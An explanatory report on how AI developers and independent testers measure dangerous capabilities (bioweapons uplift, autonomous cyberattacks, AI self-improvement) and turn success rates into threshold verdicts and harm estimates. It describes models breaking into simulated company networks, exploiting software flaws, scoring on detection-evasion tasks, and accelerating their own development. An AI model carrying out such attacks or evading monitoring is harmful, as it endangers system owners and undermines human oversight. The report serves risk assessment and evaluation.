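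The screening test has the strictest rule. To reach even the "low concern" mark, a model must meet all five grading criteria for all ten targets, using at least one method. A model with a 93% chance of full success on each target would miss the mark about half the time if the results were independent. An attacker would need only one target, so a model's success on one could matter more than its failure on the other nine.

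However, Anthropic has little confidence in this test's grading. The software may reject some approaches that could work and accept some designs that would not. Anthropic concludes that the model can get past some of the screening criteria, but not reliably. It plans to drop the test. Based on all its evidence, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 may have reached CB-1 and treats the model as if it has.

For CB-2, Anthropic used two automated tests, and the model exceeded a benchmark on each. One was the gene-therapy test. In the other, the model analyzed measurements of genetic sequences, predicted the results for further sequences, and designed new ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 skilled people. Anthropic set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the best score, and compared the model's average score over eight attempts with both.

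Mythos 5.1 exceeded the lower benchmark on both prediction and design. Anthropic also plots the eight attempts as separate points, and in prediction, one attempt beat the best human. One success in eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen. But someone who could recognize the best of several attempts would care more about that attempt than about the average. The plots omit attempts that scored below the median human.

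Anthropic also asked specialists to develop dangerous scenarios with the model's help and rate its contribution from 0 to 4. A 0 means that the model provided nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means that it provided rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, but another gave it a 0. The average of these three ratings is 2, which none of the three chemists chose. Anthropic avoids this problem by plotting each expert's rating. Nobody gave the model a 4, which matters because CB-2 is about replacing world-leading specialists.

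A defensive exercise provided some evidence in the other direction. Five teams used AI to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise, though specialists were slightly better at spotting technical details.

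Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Its reasons were that the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and gave unjustifiably precise estimates. Users without expertise often failed to notice such mistakes. Anthropic considers the automated tests necessary for the decision but not sufficient.

The reasons are plausible, but they are harder for an outsider to check than a score. They also come partly from tests of a helpful-only version, in which Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced than in the released model. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty, and even though its verdict was "not crossed", it has kept stronger biological safeguards on Mythos 5.1 than on its less capable models.

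In a test of whether a model could run an influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated.

Anthropic's approach used to be more mechanical. For its autonomy tests in 2023 and 2024, it set a minimum success rate for each task to count as passed, then counted how many tasks the model passed. Under this kind of rule, a model can pass with a low success rate if the minimum is low. With a minimum of 20%, for example, a model that succeeds 45% of the time on every task would pass them all, while one that succeeds 19% of the time would pass none.

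### A verdict based on a few successes

OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

The automated tests alone would not have been enough to determine Astra's risk level. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of them in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory. Another test used mostly unknown flaws in software similar to OpenAI's own. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and its predecessor on one, so both would have failed if the pass threshold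 had been 50%.

OpenAI's experts therefore asked Astra to attack real, widely used software in a laboratory. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, the model broke into a browser, though the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate exercise, it needed less than 12 hours to gain higher privileges on a well-protected operating system.

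These successes do not provide a success rate, but the Critical level concerns what a model can do, and one verified success shows that the model can do something. A failure would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't, since a longer attempt or a better prompt might have succeeded. It is less clear how far the successes generalize, because OpenAI's definition refers to "many" protected systems and these exercises covered a browser and an operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's verdict therefore also depends on a judgment about what the model could do on other systems.

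OpenAI had acted before it reached a final verdict. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level after recent tests and expert assessments. The company then tightened its internal security and paused work that did not meet the new requirements. In a later post before the launch, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would initially have access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. "Cannot rule out" is a useful third option between a pass and a fail because it lets a developer add protections while the evidence is still incomplete.

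### Google's warning thresholds

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An alert threshold is supposed to warn Google that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for earlier Gemini models, which put it above the alert threshold. But it could not solve any of 13 newer challenges from start to finish. These simulate complete attacks with several stages, and Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Google kept its cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was later also found to be above the alert threshold and below the critical level, according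 to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary of Google's document.

Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. This suits a warning threshold, because a false alarm leads only to further investigation. But how capable a model must be to solve a challenge depends heavily on the number of attempts. For a 95% chance of solving one, a model needs a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt if it gets 200 attempts, and about 26% if it gets ten. Because Google varies the number of attempts with the model and the difficulty of the challenge, a change in how many challenges are solved could partly reflect a change in the number of attempts.

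The newer challenges combine this lenient rule with all-or-nothing grading of each attack. The score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not easily carry out whole attacks by itself, but weaker evidence about how much it would help a skilled attacker who could take over when the model got stuck.

In its tests of AI research, Google accounts more carefully for whether a model can choose its best result. On most tasks, the model can see its own scores, so Google simulates 16 attempts and uses the highest score. On one task the scores are hidden, so Google uses the average instead. It also publishes confidence intervals for each task. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score was well below the alert threshold.

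A verdict can also change because the threshold changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level, but later analysis found that it had not. Google then revised its policy to focus more directly on real-world harm. Under the revised policy, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, but Google kept the safeguards in place. Someone who knew only the verdicts might think the newer model was less capable in this area.

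The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harms that are significant but less than severe. These levels apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to the combined area of AI research and misalignment. With this intermediate category, Google does not have to treat a model below the critical level as harmless.

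Under its framework, Google considers a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if it finds that the model has reached neither a tracked nor a critical level. A mistaken finding could therefore lead Google to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. When a model passes an alert threshold, Google may respond by changing the threshold, provided that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious, but it means that alert counts from different years may not be comparable.

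In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applied the new structure to the company's latest model. It separately assesses the tracked and critical levels for weapons and for loss of control. It also assesses AI research more broadly, an area where all three developers now rely on much more than test scores.

### The threshold for AI research

Developers worry that AI could speed up its own development too much for people to manage the risks. Anthropic's threshold for this risk is met if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

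In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition. Its main evidence was that staff had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing them, especially the more senior researchers. The company also saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

Further support came from an internal test in which a model must find the causes of real technical problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. Anthropic expects that a model capable of replacing its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. A score below 85% is evidence that a model can't fully replace the staff, but a higher score would not prove that it could, because the test covers only part of their job.

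METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined Mythos 5.1 before its release. It received the results of 212 benchmarks, interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff, and had ten working days to run its own tests. The model was particularly good at tasks with clear and frequent feedback, but remained below expert level on those that required more judgment. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with the company's own threshold.

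METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, was published on November 5 and drew on more of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research. The public version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

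A doubling in METR's estimate may not be the doubling that Anthropic was looking for in September. METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, which is only part of AI progress, and it attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If progress were twice as fast and AI accounted for 70% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.7. A threshold that strictly required AI to double the pace would then count as "not crossed", even though the pace had doubled.

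On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended financial filing that it had met the threshold. It changed the September verdict because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of a new test score or what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

OpenAI's rating for AI self-improvement also changed in the autumn. Astra solved 78% of 41 real debugging problems from OpenAI's research, a score the company said was below its indicative threshold for High. If that figure represents one attempt at each problem, the 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 88%, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the related GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra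 in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Both models had the same biology and cybersecurity levels as the original Astra.

Google, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of its whole research process in October, although it said that AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure can show gradual change long before Google reaches a new conclusion.

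Anthropic also said in its September report that it was less confident than before that the risk was low, because its most concrete tests had become saturated and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. The report's verdict did not convey this drop in confidence.

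## What do government institutes and independent testers report?

Outside testers do not decide whether a developer releases a model, so they have less need to reduce their results to a pass or fail. They mostly publish success rates, averages and curves. These still leave out some of the results, which can change how dangerous a model looks.

### Four descriptions of ten attacks

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the model's results on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, as a completion rate, an average number of steps completed, a range from the worst attempt to the best, and a curve of progress against computing budget.

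Mythos Preview's completion rate, 3 in 10, comes closest to the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Its average of 22 steps also counts partial progress but does not describe a typical attempt. The three complete attacks make up 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's failed attempts therefore went only a little further than Opus's average attempt, and its three complete attacks account for most of the six-step gap between the two models.

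An average score also depends on whether it counts steps or milestones. The 32 steps form nine milestones, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores the same range by milestones. An attempt that stops just short of a milestone therefore gets no credit for the steps completed since the previous one.

The band on UK AISI's chart shows the lowest and highest number of steps that any attempt had completed at each budget. It is not a confidence interval. If a model makes one more attempt under the same conditions, the chance that the result falls outside the band can be up to 18% after ten attempts and 33% after five. The top of the band is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can retry, but it doesn't show how often the model gets that far. The band would reach step 32, a complete attack, whether one attempt in ten got there or nine did.

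Bands also tend to widen as testers add attempts. UK AISI averaged 15 attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to 100 million. The band could narrow and the average could shift at 10 million tokens just because fewer attempts remain. A dashed line on the chart marks the change.

The curve shows how much the result depends on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expects that it would have gone further with more tokens. Its completion rate therefore applies only to that budget, and probably underestimates what an attacker with a larger one could achieve.

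Token counts are a poor guide to cost because prices vary widely between models. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs would help only if some of them got past the point where DeepSeek usually stalls. DeepSeek's average progress was well behind that of Opus.

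A flat curve doesn't show why the model stopped making progress. UK AISI points out that the model may lack the skill for a particular step, or may be unable to keep a long operation going. Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its score of zero was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. UK AISI reported in May that a later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

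These figures all describe attacks on The Last Ones, an easy target with no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The attack also starts after network access has been gained. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

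### What "first model to solve" conveys

UK AISI introduced Mythos Preview's result by saying that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 later completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts. The original Mythos Preview had the same observed rate, so being first did not mean that it succeeded more often.

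Whether a model is the first to succeed also depends on how many attempts earlier models had. GPT-5.3-Codex made only five attempts with the full budget. A model with a 20% success rate would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

The later version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges, and The Decoder ran the headline *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The model's success rates were 6 in 10 on one range and 3 in 10 on the other. If those were the true rates and the results were independent, a model given one attempt at each range would complete both only 18% of the time.

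The same article describes a chart whose dashed lines show the best attempts by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, both of which reach step 32. A reader who mistook these lines for averages would think the models usually completed the attack.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a much harder range, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The model had to take control of the company's research systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

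The phrase "first to solve" would also apply here, but these results are far stronger than 3 in 10. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is 74% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs, and 72% to 100% for 11 in 11.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Excluding that run is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with what the model was doing. Counting it as a failure would lower the observed success rate to 92%. Testers should always report such exclusions, because a rate based only on completed runs would be too high if runs that were going badly were more likely to crash.

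Press coverage can give a different impression depending on whether it emphasizes the best run or a typical one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest of 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also reports the median run, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Both Astra models succeeded every time, so their success rates no longer show which is more capable. Their speeds do, but a pass-fail result would hide them. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours for the other model. That difference could matter in a real attack. If defenders had a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, the intruder would have a 45% chance of lasting 15.4 hours but only an 11% chance of lasting 42.6 hours.

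Zero Energy had no such defenders. It ran automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains. UK AISI had also:

- switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public can do with them;
- turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and related protections, because they worked poorly in the simulation;
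- left out security updates from September 2026 onward;
- built a small network without cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. It let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into its outward-facing computers. All 23 successes were on this one network. They are good evidence that the models can break into it reliably, but much weaker evidence about how many other networks the models could break into.

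Other limitations could make the results too low. Zorz reports that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide might improve performance, and that UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. UK AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

### Solved at least once, or solved on average

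For two of its three test suites, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both the number of tasks the model solved at least once and the average success rate.

| Test | Solved at least once | Astra's average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 | 59% | 27% |
| Short tasks: network attacks | All | 100% | 94% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | All | 100% | 85% |
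| Short tasks: evasion | All but two | 52% | 51% |

The model's 59% success rate on the long scenarios means that it fails about two times in five, although "9 of 10" could give the impression that it nearly always succeeds. Together, the two figures imply an average success rate of about 66% on the nine scenarios it solved. It might succeed about two-thirds of the time on each of the nine, or always succeed on five and succeed 22.5% of the time on each of the other four. With a 50% cut-off, it would pass nine scenarios in the first case and five in the second.

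Irregular does not say how many attempts the model made at each scenario, so readers cannot tell how much retries contributed to the count of nine.

Irregular gives a single count for the short tasks, 20 solved out of 22. Astra averaged 100% on network attacks and on exploiting flaws, so both unsolved tasks must concern evasion, which in cybersecurity usually means avoiding detection. Evasion is also the only category in which Astra barely improved on its predecessor. The count of 20 does not show this weakness, which could matter a great deal against a company that monitors its network but would matter much less on The Last Ones, where a model can set off any number of alarms.

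In Irregular's third suite, FrontierCyber, models look for ways to attack real software and devices. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These rates are much more informative than the total. Most of the relative improvement was on Easy challenges, and neither model solved an Elite one. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are imperfect.

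However, neither the total nor the rates by difficulty reflect how severe the flaws are. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also found that a phone app with permission to read text messages could change or delete them. If each of these solved one challenge, they counted equally toward the 86. Irregular withholds technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in real systems. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but publishing the number of attempts per challenge would not help an attacker exploit the flaws.

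### Months behind the frontier

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has often compared Chinese models with American ones. In 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks. GovConExec, a news outlet for government contractors, reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. This comparison does not give either model's success rate. A gap of about that size could mean rates of 60% and 50% or rates of 12% and 10%, and the danger would be very different in each case.

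CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It found the model about eight months behind the leading American models on a combined measure of capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model that Z.ai released in June.

UK AISI tested the same two models on cybersecurity alone. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as a leading model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. The size of the gap therefore depends on the kind of test, which a single figure in months does not show. UK AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

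The short tasks also provide less evidence about expert-level ability than their number suggests, because only 8 of the 70 are at that level. Always solving one more of those 8 would raise a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. UK AISI plots each of its four difficulty levels separately, which at least prevents results on the 18 easiest tasks from hiding failures on the hardest ones.

### A time horizon is also a cut-off

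METR summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon. It measures how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 50% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The same model's horizon for an 80% success rate was 27 minutes.

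Both numbers come from one curve. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which means that the success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58, which gives these success rates:

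| Time a skilled person needs | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The model can do some tasks that are longer than its 50% horizon. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would complete almost a third of tasks that take a person 20 hours. Someone who wants to delegate work may care more about the 80% horizon, but for dangerous tasks that an attacker can retry, a 10% or 20% horizon might be more relevant than the 50% or 80% horizon.

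The curve's shape is an assumption, and it can fit the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes but succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The critique also objects that people drew sweeping conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

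METR acknowledges much of this uncertainty in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which explains that about 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and that none takes longer than 30 hours. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.5, the upper end was more than four times the estimate. METR did not believe the model's real ability was that high, but the suite had too few long tasks to rule it out.

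Adding such tasks takes a lot of work because people have to complete them first. A reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that collecting human completion times for two of the existing test suites took several researcher-years, and that the set is incomplete. It adds that most work lasting more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained, so a task that testers can run in isolation may not represent it well.

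UK AISI says METR's results imply that the 50% horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, a twofold error in the horizon equals about four months of progress. The gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons equals about 14 months, if both grow equally fast. The choice of cut-off can therefore matter more than the statistical uncertainty. A lag of a given number of months also represents a larger gap in task length when progress is faster. An eight-month lag corresponds to tasks 3.7 times as long if horizons double every 4.2 months, but less than twice as long if they double half as fast.

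### What the reports disclose

The table compares the information available to readers who want to check or reuse four sets of results. METR's row includes the run-by-run data METR published with its original 2025 time-horizon study.

| Results | Success rates | Number of runs | Uncertainty | Budget | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | Completion rate and average steps | Yes, for each model | Worst-to-best band, no confidence interval | 100 million tokens, with a curve | No |
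| UK AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | Average for each difficulty level, not for each task | Five per task | None stated | 2.5 million tokens per attempt | No |
| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | Average for each suite or category, not for each task | Not stated | None stated | Not stated | No |
| METR, time horizons | Fitted curve, with individual results in the data | Yes, in the data | 95% confidence interval | Not part of the headline figure | Yes, for the original study |

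## Can test results be turned into estimates of expected harm?

Test results can be turned into estimates of expected harm by multiplying the success rate by several other quantities, such as the number of attackers and the loss from each success. But testers measure only the success rate, and often nobody knows the other quantities to within a factor of ten.

### From a test score to an annual loss

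In an invented case of invoice fraud, a model breaks into a company's email, finds an unpaid invoice and changes the bank details so that the payment goes to a criminal. In a simulated company, the model manages this in 30% of about 200 attempts, so it would fail a test with a 50% threshold. To get from that 30% to an annual loss, an analyst has to answer six more questions:

1. How many attackers use the model? Suppose 100 criminal groups do.
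2. How often does each one try? At 1,000 times a year, the groups make 100,000 attempts.
3. How many attempts get past the developer's safeguards, such as refusals and account bans? If 20% do, 20,000 remain, and the model succeeds in 30% of those, or 6,000.
4. What else has to go right for the criminals? The company must pay the altered invoice, and the criminals must withdraw the money before the bank recalls it. If this happens 5% of the time, there are 300 completed frauds.
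5. How much does each fraud cost? At $100,000, the total is $30 million.
6. What would have happened without the model? If the same groups would have stolen $15 million by other means, the model adds the other $15 million.

The attackers' skill affects several of these answers. A skilled criminal might rescue an attempt when the model gets stuck, while a novice might waste a successful one by using a bank account that is quickly frozen. Analysts therefore often do a separate calculation for each type of attacker and add up the results.

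An estimate that includes only some of these quantities can look more complete than it is. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, and combines how often each model gives a harmful answer with how severe those answers are into a figure for "expected harm". This figure leaves out how many people will ask, what they intend and whether they have a laboratory, so it does not measure harm in the world. Combining frequency and severity can also hide differences between models. If one model answers 20% of dangerous requests with an average severity of 60 out of 100, and another answers 60% with an average severity of 20, frequency times severity is 12 for both. An attacker who can keep asking would prefer the first model, because its harmful answers are more severe.

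Jin and colleagues state that they do not measure realized harm. An AI model assigns their severity scores, and its scores were 18.4 points higher than those of three human experts on a 100-point scale. The paper therefore uses the scores only to rank models, not as an absolute measure of severity.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Most of the numbers in the fraud example are guesses. The table gives each one a range that the analyst thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The ranges are symmetrical as ratios, so the number of groups is as likely to be below 10 as above 1,000.

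| Input | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups using the model | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | 48% |
| Attempts per group per year | 1,000 | 330 to 3,000 | 11% |
| Attempts that get past safeguards | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4% |
| Success rate in the test | 30% | 25% to 36% | 0.3% |
| Successes that lead to a completed fraud | 5% | 1% to 25% | 24% |
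| Average loss per fraud | $100,000 | $33,000 to $300,000 | 11% |
| Losses that would not have happened anyway | 50% | 33% to 75% | 1.5% |

Analysts usually combine such ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs here are independent and lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, a formula can replace the simulation. It gives a median added loss of $15 million a year, a mean of $114 million and a 95th percentile of $412 million.

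The mean is nearly eight times the median because a few very high possible values raise it. Multiplying the central estimates gives the median, so an analyst who used that figure as the expected loss would greatly understate it.

An exceedance curve shows the probability that losses exceed each amount. These are five points on the curve for the fraud example:

| Added annual loss | Probability of exceeding it |
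|---|---|
| $1 million | 91% |
| $10 million | 58% |
| $100 million | 17% |
| $1 billion | 1.9% |
| $10 billion | 0.06% |

When there are hundreds of frauds a year, good and bad luck mostly average out, so this curve mainly reflects uncertainty about the inputs. For rare catastrophes, the curve must also account for chance, because most years would have no losses.

The number of criminal groups accounts for almost half of the uncertainty in the loss, and the success rate accounts for almost none. (The shares in the table refer to the variance of the logarithm of the loss.) If testers knew that the model's success rate was exactly 30%, the 95th percentile of the loss would fall only from $412 million to $410 million. If investigators knew that exactly 100 groups were using the model, the 95th percentile would fall to $163 million and the mean to $43 million. The test still matters, because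 a model with a 60% success rate would double all the loss estimates. But once testers have 200 runs, learning more about the criminals would improve the estimate far more than another 200 runs.

Assuming that the inputs are independent also has a large effect. Easy profits might attract more groups and lead each group to try more often. If those two inputs always rose and fell together, the 95th percentile would double to about $820 million. But banks might respond to a wave of fraud with stricter checks. If more groups always meant a lower chance of completing each fraud, the 95th percentile would fall to about $100 million.

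### Published estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, has made one of the most detailed attempts at such a calculation. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked scores on one benchmark to a single input to the calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) then described a general method. The method produces statements such as "there is an X% probability that annual cyber damage exceeds Y dollars", each of which is a point on an exceedance curve.

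In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of completing each step and the damage from a success. They began with historical data from before attackers made much use of AI. Then they estimated how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 capture-the-flag exercises) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities).

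The link to the benchmarks brings back a kind of cut-off, because the estimates depend on the hardest task the AI model can solve, not on its success rate at each task. Two models that can solve the same hardest task would get the same risk estimate, even if one were much more reliable.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made up to 50 estimates, one for each of the attack's ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again.

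For the other eight attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers combined all the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation that drew each set of inputs from a single expert, so the final range reflects both disagreement between experts and each expert's uncertainty.

In seven of the nine cases, the AI models available in late 2025 increased the estimated annual loss. A model able to solve every task on both benchmarks increased it further. No single input explained the increases across all the attacks. The largest relative increase from the late-2025 models was for phishing by amateurs who alter a company's invoices, much like the invented fraud, but that estimate came from the simulated experts.

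In the ransomware case, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were also so skewed that the mean was above the 75th percentile, as in the fraud example.

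In two cases, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulation implied that the AI models of 2025 made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools might hinder attackers. The simulated experts also often gave narrower ranges than those in the historical data, which lowers the mean even if the central estimate stays the same, as in the fraud example.

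These results assume that attackers can use a model's full capabilities without being blocked by safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their benchmarks are also becoming outdated, since the best models could solve about 93% of Cybench by July 2026.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published that month, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the global cost of cybercrime. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, and divided that cost among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they made assumptions about how many more attempts AI would cause and how often those would succeed.

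For example, they assumed that criminals already make 2 million attempts a year at business email fraud and similar scams, and that each success costs $250,000. In this example, AI adds 15% more attempts, and 20% of the added attempts succeed, which increases losses by $15 billion a year.

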